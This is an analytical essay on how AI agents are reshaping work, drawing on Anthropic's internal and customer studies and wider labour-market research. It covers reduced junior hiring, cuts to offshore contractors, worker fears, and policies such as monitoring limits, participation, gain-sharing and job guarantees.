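Anthropic has rearranged its work around AI more thoroughly than most companies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the agents' hours first exceeded the employees' in March. Engineers' code commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose fivefold in six months.

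An agent's hour isn't equivalent to an employee's hour, and one employee can run several agents at once, so these numbers don't show that agents do six times as much work as people. Commits also vary in size, so five times as many may not be five times as much useful software.

People have become the bottleneck in Claude sessions, where waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time. By Amdahl's law, an agent that worked instantly would make such a session only 1.25 times faster. But waiting isn't necessarily wasteful. If an employee starts an agent before lunch and reads the result afterwards, the company loses almost nothing while the agent sits idle. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

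Among other things, agents wait for people to read their work. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the estimates as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers can run tests on code instead of reading every line, but somebody still has to decide what is safe to leave unread.

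Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", the work of managing agents. They write specifications for groups of agents, set one agent to review another's output, and give agents performance reviews. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. These figures are shares of Claude sessions, not of the whole working day.

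Not everyone will like the new job. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Another employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Hochstein connects this to cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in dangerous industries since the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and adds entirely new tasks, rather than just reducing the amount.

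The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that increase comes from the company's growth and from hiring for non-technical roles, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. They may be using the time for decisions that agents can't make, as a company would hope when it moves people toward bottleneck tasks.

The report describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Agents can coordinate only what they can read, so a company that depends on them will want its employees to leave a written record. An employee's work may become more interesting but also more visible to the company. Reorganising jobs therefore leaves in place the conditions that make people feel watched, and can add to them.

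Anthropic has moved people to other work as well. One product design team wrote short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page, until it started using AI to write them in spring 2026. The team then moved on to writing evaluations, which test what a model can do, and prompts for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. The company says it tries to identify jobs at risk and reassign the people in them.

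Moving jobs toward what AI cannot yet do is much easier for Anthropic than for most employers. Anthropic has grown to more than 3,500 people and keeps creating new roles, while a company with steady sales may have no vacancies to move anyone into. Anthropic employees also wrote the study, and critics of the October report noted that the company wants to sell shares. The figures on meetings and sessions come from records, so they are harder to inflate than the customers' ratings of value. But they describe one unusual software company, and Anthropic chose which figures to publish.

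### When the next model arrives

Huxiu describes an operations manager in the customer study who woke at three in the morning, worried about her career. She asked Claude how she could stand out enough that AI couldn't do all of her work. Any answer may be out of date within a year.

In the 2025 study, Anthropic's engineers said they kept strategy, design and matters of "taste" for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Over the six months before that study, design and planning had grown from 1% to 10% of the tasks staff did with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Code review may be the next kind of work to shift to AI. Faisal lists it among the tasks that models cannot do, but in the same week Paktechstan, the site that published his article, reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, which uses AI agents to review, fix and approve code changes.

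A worker who moves to a new task needs to know roughly how long it will last. Suppose a new model comes out every six months and each has a one-in-five chance of taking over her task. After two years and four new models, the chance that she still has the task is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. If retraining took her three months, the move may well have been worthwhile, but she should expect to move again.

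Some human tasks should last longer than others, depending on why people do them now. People still make decisions that require taste mainly because models are bad at them. One chief technology officer in the customer study called Claude a terrible product manager because deciding which features matter depends on taste. Progress may be slow because a programmer can test within minutes whether code runs, but a company may need a year to learn whether it built the right feature, which leaves AI developers with less to train a model on. Taste could still be learned, though, and the engineers who kept planning for themselves in 2025 were handing more of that planning to AI.

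Anthropic's own staffing also gives reason to doubt that product managers' jobs are safe. Hochstein notes with surprise that the company now has 17 engineers for each product manager, and that the ratio has been rising. If deciding what to build were the bottleneck, we would expect more product managers per engineer. Perhaps engineers now make many of those decisions themselves, which would be another case of broadened roles. If so, a specialist's job could disappear even though people still do the task.

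Accountability, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a model can do. A court can punish a lawyer for a false statement in a filing, but not Claude. A person will have to sign for as long as the law requires it. But one lawyer can sign many documents, especially if she doesn't read them closely, so the requirement doesn't protect the number of people who do the task. A firm that presses its signatories for speed can also turn their signatures into a formality.

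Whether trust and client relations stay with people depends on what clients want. A property developer whose building is three months late will probably want to hear from a person who can make a decision. But people get used to relying on machines. One Anthropic engineer compared his use of Claude to Google Maps, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and later for his daily commute. Clients may change in the same way, starting with routine questions. The construction managers' conversations about large problems look safer from automation than their phone calls did, but clients could eventually send their own agents to those meetings.

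Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when people do only the last 10% of a job, that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them ten times as productive. A tenfold gain is Amdahl's limit for a job in which AI does 90% of the work instantly. With that gain, a company can keep all its staff busy only if customers want ten times as much of what it produces. If they want twice as much, the company needs a fifth of its staff. A month later, Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

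Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise says that in the longer term, AI may lead to a world in which "people work far less". Anthropic sells this technology and considers that outcome possible, yet it advises its customers to move people toward the remaining human tasks. The advice can still be good for the next few years, but a leader who tells workers that redeployment will keep their jobs permanently safe is promising something that Anthropic doesn't confidently expect.

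### Who trains the next experts

Bottleneck tasks mostly need experience, and people used to get that experience from the tasks AI now does. At one law firm in the customer study, AI could write first drafts of some legal documents, so junior lawyers no longer had to. The firm worried that lawyers who had never written such documents wouldn't be able to judge whether AI had done it well. It changed the process so that junior and senior lawyers revise the AI's drafts together.

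One company decided it could do without junior analysts rather than move their jobs toward work AI cannot yet do. This works as long as the executives who now query the databases have years of experience with the figures and notice when one looks wrong, but their successors may not have that experience.

Anthropic has made a choice closer to the second company's. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and from 21% of its technical staff in early 2025 to 14%. The number of junior hires probably fell too, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that vacancies for these roles had also plummeted since December. The percentages alone don't show this, because 9% would be as many juniors as 27% was if the company had tripled its technical hiring.

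Hochstein links the fall to the hiring managers' new emphasis on autonomy and judgement. He infers that they think agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks but can't yet replace seniors' judgement. He calls the trend "unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

No single company has much reason to prevent that. A junior's drafts used to pay for part of her training, because the firm could bill for them or avoid paying someone else to write them. When AI writes the drafts, the firm pays the full cost of training her. Once she is good, a competitor that trained nobody can hire her away, so every firm would be better off if the others trained juniors.

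The law firm's solution also requires senior lawyers to spend time teaching, and their time is the bottleneck. A senior lawyer who needs four hours to judge a document can finish ten in a 40-hour week, but only eight if working through each one with a junior adds an hour. A leader who measures the firm by documents per week will be tempted to drop the joint sessions.

Revising drafts may not teach people as much as writing them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool with or without AI. According to the summary in *Augment Engineering*, those who delegated all the coding to AI were somewhat more productive but understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it. The law firm's juniors have a senior lawyer to explain why a sentence has to change, so they may learn more than developers working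 alone with a model.

That kind of contact is becoming rarer elsewhere. A senior engineer told Anthropic's researchers in 2025 that juniors "don't come to me with questions as often", because they ask Claude first. Claude may answer the question just as well, but the senior engineer doesn't find out what the junior is struggling with.

Employers might keep hiring beginners if they gave them harder work. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) asked companies to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level tasks. It randomly assigned each company a scenario with either simple tasks or tasks that required professional judgement and independent problem-solving, then asked how likely the company would be to use AI instead of hiring someone. According to the paper's subtitle, task complexity reduces the risk of automation. Because the vacancy was imaginary, the answers may not predict what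 the companies would do with a real budget. A company that gives a beginner complex work from her first day also still needs somebody experienced to spend time teaching her.

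## Whether workers have reason to fear for their jobs

Job insecurity is a belief about the future, so an employee can fear for her job for years at a company that never dismisses anyone. *Job Insecurity* (Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt, 1984) defines it as "perceived powerlessness to maintain desired continuity in a threatened job situation". By that definition, someone who knows her department will close but already has a better offer isn't insecure, although she is certain to lose her job.

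Hellgren, Sverke and Isaksson (1999) added in *A Two-dimensional Approach to Job Insecurity* that people can fear losing what makes a job worth having, such as good pay or decent working conditions. The document reviewers whose company wanted to double their output could reasonably fear this even if they were all sure to keep their jobs.

Monitoring matters more to workers who fear for their jobs. Suppose a supervisor gets a monthly report that ranks a team of 12 by documents finished, and all 12 are equally good. Chance decides who comes last, and each worker has a 65% chance of coming last at least once in a year. In a secure team, that leads to an awkward conversation at worst. But if the workers have heard that one of them will lose their job, the same ranking could decide who it is. The company collects no more data than before, but the workers now have reason to pick the shortest documents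 and to stop helping colleagues.

When workers under top-down automation feel watched, part of what bothers them may therefore be the prospect of cuts.

### What the 58 companies did

Anthropic summarises its interviews with customers as describing "few layoffs but reduced hiring". Huxiu and Neely give the counts behind that summary.

| What interviewees reported | Companies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
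| Automation eliminated a position and someone lost a job | 2 |
| The company hired less because of AI | About two-thirds, or roughly 39 |
| The company cut outside contractors | 9 |
| The company hired more because of AI | 10 |

The groups can overlap. If two-thirds means 39, the four rows add up to 60, more than the number of companies. A firm could hire fewer customer service staff and more people to set up its AI tools, and Neely reports that most of the extra hiring was for rolling out the tools. The five companies that dismissed people for refusing to use AI are counted separately.

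Counting companies also doesn't show how many workers were affected. The two companies that eliminated positions may have dismissed two people between them or several hundred. A ten-person startup that decides not to hire an eleventh employee counts as much as a manufacturer that cancels 500 vacancies. The ten companies that hired more could, in principle, have added more jobs than the other 39 held back.

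The count of eliminated positions can also miss some job losses. If AI does half of each of two employees' work, a company can give the rest to one and dismiss the other, and an interviewee might not describe that as automation eliminating a position. The researchers interviewed people who could speak for a company that uses Claude, so they were unlikely to have talked to anyone it had already dismissed.

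The six startups' estimate that they would need four times the staff without AI is even harder to convert into a number of lost jobs. A startup with 10 employees would need 40, but nobody held the other 30 jobs and lost them, and a company that had to pay 40 people might never have found investors. The estimate does suggest that new companies may create fewer jobs than they used to, which matters to people looking for work.

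### How a workforce shrinks without layoffs

Most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, according to Neely. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. The head of engineering at a health company told the researchers that the company had bought a lot of extra capacity as tokens, so it didn't need to hire as many people.

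A company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it replaces only some of the employees who leave. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees that loses 12% of them each year and replaces half of those who leave would have 940 employees after one year and about 734 after five.

| Plan for the year | People hired | Staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 10% | 220 | 1,100 |
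| Stay the same size | 120 | 1,000 |
| Replace half of those who leave | 60 | 940 |
| Replace nobody | 0 | 880 |

If a company stays the same size instead of growing by 10%, it hires 45% fewer people, and its employees may not notice any change. If it replaces only half of the people who leave, it shrinks by just 6% but halves its hiring. In both cases, job seekers outside the company bear most of the loss.

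Employers can make quite large cuts through attrition if they make them slowly. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ впевнено скорочує персонал американських компаній*, a Ukrainian article on AI and American jobs, mentions a forecast that AI will eliminate up to 15% of US jobs over five years. With 12% of staff leaving each year, employers could cut that many jobs by leaving just over a quarter of their vacancies unfilled. But the cuts would not be spread so evenly, and resignations in sales do little to help document reviewers whose company no longer needs them.

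A company that wants to shrink faster than people leave has to lay people off, and fewer people leave when other employers aren't hiring. If turnover in the example fell from 12% to 6%, the company could shrink by only 60 people a year through resignations, even if it replaced none of them. A general slowdown in hiring therefore makes layoffs more likely at companies that still want to cut staff.

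The slowdown also makes losing a job worse. Suppose an employee has a 2% chance of dismissal in a given year and would need three months to find other work. If weak hiring stretches the search to nine months, her expected time out of work triples, so she has good reason to be more afraid even though her employer is no more likely to dismiss her.

Relying on resignations to reduce staff can also make employees suspicious. Because the company benefits when somebody quits, employees may wonder whether a higher target or a new dashboard is meant to push them out. Neither Huxiu nor Neely describes a company that did this, but an employee who has watched three colleagues leave without being replaced can't easily rule it out.

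### Contractors go first

The clearest losses of existing work in the study were among outside contractors. Nine companies cut contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, much of it offshore. Huxiu describes a finance firm that dropped more than 100 offshore data and development contractors. An executive at another company fired an overseas design firm because AI did the work faster, better and more cheaply.

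Contractors would plausibly lose work first, because a client can usually let a contract expire without severance pay or a painful meeting. A client that sent work abroad also had to write down what it wanted, and those instructions are much of what an AI agent needs. They may already contain the kind of tacit knowledge that protects an experienced employee.

Cuts to foreign contractors don't count as domestic layoffs, so a study can find very few layoffs while people in other countries lose work. Faisal reports that the researchers consider the contractor cuts a possible early warning for the international business services industry. An outsourcing firm that loses a contract can avoid layoffs by moving its staff to another client, but that gets harder if many clients leave at once.

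### The wider labour market

The best-known evidence from outside the study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford paper based on data from ADP, a large American payroll company. The paper found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

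The 13% is a decline relative to the least exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations had risen by 5%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 9%. The researchers also adjusted for how each employer was doing, so a company that shrank in all occupations would not produce the result. Neely (1 December 2026) summarises the Stanford research as finding that young workers in exposed jobs lag their peers mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers leave open how much of this AI caused.

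Anthropic's earlier labour market study reached a similar conclusion in 2026. *Anthropic*, an article in the British newspaper City AM, reports that AI had not yet caused job losses but that hiring was slowing. One reason for the lack of job losses was the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. By Anthropic's measure, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration, but actual use of Claude covered far less. According to the study, legal constraints, technical problems and the need for human oversight were likely to keep that gap open, possibly for years.

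Other researchers have found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on earnings or hours. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the Budget Lab at Yale (2025) examined how quickly Americans were changing occupations and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Both studies use data from before companies widely adopted AI agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

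They are also compatible with the Stanford result. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employment, a 13% fall in their employment would lower the total by about a quarter of one percent, which a study of averages could easily miss.

The main dispute is over what caused the fall. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back just as ChatGPT came out. Morgan Frank's finding that jobs exposed to AI were already doing worse before ChatGPT's release supports this explanation. The economy has also been weak more recently, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public*, reported in November that US hiring was stuck near 50,000 jobs a month. Employers tend to stop recruiting beginners first in any slowdown.

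Two comparisons of companies that use AI with companies that don't have produced different results for junior workers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoumi, 2025) covers about 285,000 American firms and classifies a firm as an adopter if it advertised jobs for people to integrate generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept rising.

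Ramp, which tracks business spending, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, studied nearly 22,000 companies. They found that firms that spent an average of at least $30 per employee per month on AI in their first three months of using it increased their headcount by 10.2%, as Сизов reports, and entry-level jobs grew too. According to Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, this growth happened over the first two years of adoption.

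The Ramp and Revelio sample leans toward technology-minded firms, some of which may have been venture-backed and already growing. A startup that has just raised money can buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same month without either causing the other. The report includes the caveat that it doesn't show AI creating jobs everywhere. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoumi's adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring, but a firm's general health is a weaker explanation for their finding that juniors lost ground while seniors gained.

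Layoff announcements are more alarming. Companies had linked nearly 90,000 job cuts to AI by May 2026, according to Сизов. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a tracker on a commercial website, put the total for 2026 at more than 170,000 workers in its October update. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the tracker's cuts were American, they would be about 1% of US layoffs and discharges over the same months. Announcements are also poor evidence that AI caused the cuts, because an executive who has to cut staff after a bad year may prefer to tell investors that AI made the company more efficient.

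### What workers expect

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions about the coming years (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary of the research (박, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). Employed Americans expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up an average of 28% of their working time by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%.

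The difference is even greater at the top of the range, where only 5% of US workers but more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they do now. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what that would mean for jobs.

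Anthropic's employees see new models early, which is a reason to take their forecast seriously, but they mostly know one unusual company where AI is already very good at much of the work. Of the employees who use AI at work, 59% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the surveyed American adults who use it at work. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, so their answers may not be fully representative even after weighting.

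None of these questions measures job insecurity directly. A worker can expect AI to do half her work and look forward to it, or expect high unemployment but feel safe in her own job. The same problem affects the broadest survey of fears, in which Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms of AI. ifeng's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) reports that 64% worried about AI taking jobs, more than worried about any other harm. Mass surveillance also ranked near the top. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a separate October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs.

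People mention fear of losing their jobs less often when they aren't choosing from a list of concerns. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI interviewer held with Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. One of them, an American technical support specialist, had already been laid off by a company that wanted to replace them with an AI system. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that one-fifth of the 80,508 respondents voiced concern about economic displacement, including some who were worried about other people's jobs.

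Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to feel that their own jobs were under threat. Among respondents who said who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. Claude inferred career stage from what respondents happened to mention, and could do so for only about half of them, so the exact gap is uncertain.

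How threatened workers felt by AI also depended on how much it sped up their work. The perceived threat was high among those whom AI slowed down, including artists and writers who found the tools too rigid but feared that clients would use them anyway. Among everyone else, it rose steadily with the speed-up. A good tool may therefore not reassure a nervous team, because the employees it helps most may be the most worried about their jobs.

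### Whose fears the evidence supports

Offshore contractors have the best-supported reason to fear losing work they already have. Nine companies isn't many, but interviewees said these companies had cut offshore contracts because of AI, and a client can easily do the same again.

For people in their early twenties who want to enter an occupation exposed to AI, the more likely danger is not being hired. The interviews, the payroll records and most of the research on individual firms point to weaker hiring, and Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors made up a falling share of Anthropic's technical hires. Weaker hiring makes it harder for graduates to find work whatever the cause, but economists still disagree about how much AI contributed compared with factors such as interest rates.

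Experienced employees have less reason to expect dismissal soon. Only two of the 58 companies reported eliminating a position and letting someone go, and the Stanford payroll data showed no general fall in employment among older workers in jobs exposed to AI. A minority could be at much greater risk than these averages suggest, such as a specialist whose job is mostly one automated process, at a company with flat sales and few resignations. She would be right to worry more than her colleagues, and a record of her output could matter a great deal if the company had to choose whom to keep.

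Most people who stay have more reason to fear that their job will get harder than that they will lose it. When a company grows without hiring, the existing staff and their AI tools have to produce the additional output. Among Claude users who said where their productivity gains went, 10% reported that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. An employee in that position may be safe from dismissal and still dislike the morning report on her output, because her manager can use it to set her next target.

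## What makes pressure from leaders easier to accept

Some people in Anthropic's interviews welcomed automation, such as the senior engineers who no longer had to spend hours checking technical standards. The engineers benefited from the change themselves, while the document reviewers faced a doubled quota and might at most receive a gift card.

Anthropic's researchers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. *Anthropic describes current organizational situations* (De Villa, 2026) includes a summary of the full study, written by ChatGPT. According to that summary, the researchers suggest that experts may be more willing to contribute what they know if employers share the productivity gains with them, for example through better and less tedious jobs, but warn that this doesn't guarantee they won't lose those jobs to AI. A more pleasant job would do little to reassure the employee who spoke of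 building their own coffin, who was presumably worried about losing it.

### Consent, compliance and trust

An employee complies when she does what her employer asks because refusing would be worse for her. She consents when she agrees and could safely have refused. Trust concerns how she expects her employer to behave afterwards. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will behave well even if nobody checks.

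People can consent to something without trusting whoever asks, as long as they can withdraw their consent later. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, secured a right like this in the video game contract its members ratified in July 2025. Game companies need performers' consent to use digital replicas of them, and performers can suspend that consent for new material during a strike. Few office workers have a comparable right. A company that makes AI use a condition of employment is asking for compliance, even if it calls the programme voluntary.

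An expert can comply with pressure to adopt AI and still keep her tacit knowledge to herself. For her to share it, she must either trust her employer or have a promise so firm that she doesn't need to.

### The paralegals and LawBot

In *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (2026), Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, advises managers to stop telling staff that AI will make them faster, which they often do. The advice is based on two studies by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College.

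For the first study, researchers interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Those whose employers required them to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning, and they became less motivated to learn. One hesitated to pick up new skills because they might be outdated within a month.

For the second, the researchers spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions were almost identical in practice area, size, pay and promotion structure, and both had an AI tool for drafting contracts, which the researchers call LawBot. One manager told the paralegals that LawBot would help them draft documents faster. They used it only for tasks they already had, and reported feeling like "just another cog in the machine".

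The other manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. They started using LawBot for legal research and case analysis, and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys. They used the tool 58% more than the first group and experimented with it 70% more.

But they also got formal training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, sessions with the vendor, mentoring, and time each week to explore the tool. The study can't separate the effect of the manager's words from the effect of this help. If paralegals in the first division used LawBot for five hours a week, 58% more would be 7.9 hours, and three hours of weekly practice time could account for the whole difference. With only two divisions, one manager may also have been better at the job. Heavier use doesn't show that the work improved or that the paralegals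 trusted the firm more.

Karunakaran says that without the help, employees see a manager's promises as "cheap talk". The study therefore supports changing people's jobs more than changing how managers promote AI. A manager who asks her team which tasks are boring and then raises everyone's target has misled them, and they will notice within weeks.

### Limits on what usage data is for

If an employee knows that nobody can hold her AI usage records against her, she can spend an afternoon on failed experiments without worrying about the consequences. She also has less reason to use AI where it doesn't help. A rule that allows the data to be used only for purposes such as buying licences and investigating security alerts would reassure her if she believed it.

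*Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice* (Alge, 2001) offers some support. In a laboratory simulation, students found computer monitoring less invasive and fairer when it covered only activity relevant to the task, and when they had some input into it. That fits the field research in which workers resented monitoring less if it was transparent and less invasive. However, the students had no job at stake, and limiting what a company collects is different from promising not to misuse what it has.

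Employers sometimes need the records, for example to find out who leaked a client's files through a chatbot. But an exception for "misconduct" also lets managers search an employee's records for a reason to get rid of them. A useful policy would specify who may open an individual's record and on what grounds, and require the company to tell the employee afterwards unless that would endanger an investigation.

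Employees can most easily believe a company's promise not to monitor their AI use when the company doesn't hold the data. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor staff, so an employer can't introduce it alone. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court found that this right didn't apply because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts.

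In the United States, a union can write limits into a contract and take violations to an arbitrator, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. Most of the others would depend on a written policy that the company can usually rewrite. The company can make the policy more believable by letting workers check that the company follows it. For example, Anthropic's Smart Reports log each time someone views the names behind a team's AI sessions. A company could show that log to a committee elected by staff, so a manager who broke the policy would risk getting caught.

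### A say in choosing and designing the tools

Workers often know better than leaders where a tool will fail. Before it built its agent, the law firm in Anthropic's study could have learned from its conflicts staff that they didn't have time for the complicated cases.

Workers also have an interest in what the tool is for. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, discusses AI search tools at the US patent office, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. If the tools only help examiners do the same work faster, the office may need less of their time. If examiners use them to analyse applications more deeply, their judgement becomes more valuable. The software could be identical in both cases, so workers who can comment only on its buttons and menus have no say in how it is used, the decision that affects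 them most.

Leaders who don't ask may also misjudge how adoption is going. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) reports on a survey by Asana, which sells software for organising work. In July and August 2026, Asana surveyed 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers about how well their organisations used AI. Executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100, and workers gave 58.2. The gap was 11.6 points at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points at larger ones.

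Executives were also more likely than workers to say that leadership had full visibility into everyday AI use (61% versus 36%). Yet 72% of executives said that employees used AI tools the company hadn't approved. If all the executives answered both questions, at least 33% of them said both things. Some may know all about the unapproved tools, but others are probably overconfident about how much leadership sees.

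Asana has an interest in the finding, since a company that thinks it coordinates AI badly is a likely customer. It also recruited both groups through a commercial survey panel, so the executives and workers weren't necessarily rating the same companies. Executives may rate everything about their organisations more highly than workers do, and a question unrelated to AI would have helped to rule that out. James Tidey, who works on Asana's AI sales strategy, warned that leaders risk mistaking compliance for genuine uptake. Leaders who count logins could easily make that mistake.

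In *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), a classic experiment on participation, Lester Coch and John French compared ways of introducing job changes at an American pyjama factory. Workers there were on piece rates, and they slowed down or quit when the company changed their jobs. Management simply explained the new job and rate to one group. Its output stayed low, and 17% of its members quit within 40 days. In two other groups, all the workers helped redesign the job. Nobody quit, and they recovered quickly and eventually produced about 14% more than before. When the remaining members of the first group later helped plan another change, they recovered quickly too.

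The groups were small. When French and two colleagues repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, they reported in 1960 that participation made no difference to output.

A more recent experiment suggests that even trivial control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts and let them choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to use it if they could adjust its answers, and it hardly mattered by how much. An employer could exploit this by letting staff choose between two tools after it has settled the quotas and job cuts. Staff might accept the tool more readily, but they would have no more influence over the quotas or the cuts.

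Contracts can give workers firmer rights. ZeniMax, a game company owned by Microsoft, has agreed to notify its testers' union when AI might affect members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks. The testers ratified their first full contract in June 2025. At the news organisation Politico, the journalists' contract required 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect their work. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by launching two AI products without proper notice or human oversight. The ruling came more than a year after the first product appeared, and workers without a union would have had no arbitrator to turn to.

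### A share in the gains

In its June policy framework on work, Anthropic describes the "central challenge" as making sure that the gains from AI are widely shared. A company can give workers their share as time, pay or ownership.

Time off is the benefit workers can most easily notice. In 2025 Convictional, a small software startup, gave its staff Fridays off without cutting their pay, and its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, credited AI with making this possible. A free Friday also weakens the ratchet effect, because people who finish early keep some of the time they save. Shorter hours are harder to take back when they are in an employment contract than when they are only announced, but in either case the employer could still expect more work from Monday to Thursday.

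Workers can verify their pay more easily if it follows a formula. In September 2025, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix agreed with its union to put 10% of its annual operating profit into staff bonuses, under a rule meant to last ten years. The company publishes its profit, so managers can't quietly decide there is nothing to share. But SK Hynix was earning that money by selling memory chips for AI, and the agreement didn't reward workers for adopting AI themselves.

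A general bonus does little to change an expert's decision. Suppose an automation project saves a company with 100 employees $200,000 a year, and the company divides 10% of that equally among them, so each gets $200. An expert who thinks helping the project would cost her $12,000 in expected earnings won't change her mind for $200.

The company could pay a worker directly for what she knows. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson include intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among policies that might encourage AI that benefits workers. With such a right, a specialist who alone understands a process could charge far more for her knowledge than ten reviewers who all know the same rules.

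Anthropic's approach is employee stock ownership. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the October report on the company's workforce: "widespread stock ownership gives employees a strong interest in the company's success". The idea is that staff who own shares also profit when automation makes the company more valuable.

Research supports a modest version of this claim. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of only 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. Even that small correlation might not be an effect of the shares, because successful firms may also be more willing to share ownership.

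An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn argues that a leading AI company can afford to share gains and move people to new jobs, while most traditional employers may not have the resources. How much an employee gains also depends on how much stock they own. If automation raises a company's share price by 5%, an employee with $200,000 in stock gains $10,000, while one with $2,000 gains $100. Many employers, including hospitals, charities and most family businesses, have no publicly traded shares to give.

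Company stock could be particularly useful to workers who fear automation, because it gains value if the project succeeds, which is also when they are most likely to lose their jobs. But they benefit only if they can keep the shares after a dismissal, and employees usually forfeit shares that haven't vested. If the company fails, they can lose their jobs and their savings together. Cash or a contribution to a diversified pension fund would carry less of that risk.

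### Commitments on jobs

A believable job guarantee is the most direct way to reassure an expert who thinks that helping with automation will make her dispensable. For example, NUMMI, a car plant in California run as a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota, had a union contract that ruled out layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival. In 1988, when the plant was using less than 60% of its capacity, NUMMI kept its workers and sent some to training.

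Paul Adler described the plant in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993). Workers timed their own tasks with stopwatches, looked for faster methods and wrote down the best one for everybody to follow. This gave management the kind of knowledge that Donald Roy's colleagues in the machine shop had hidden from the time-study man. Productivity was about twice as high as at the General Motors plant that was on the site before.

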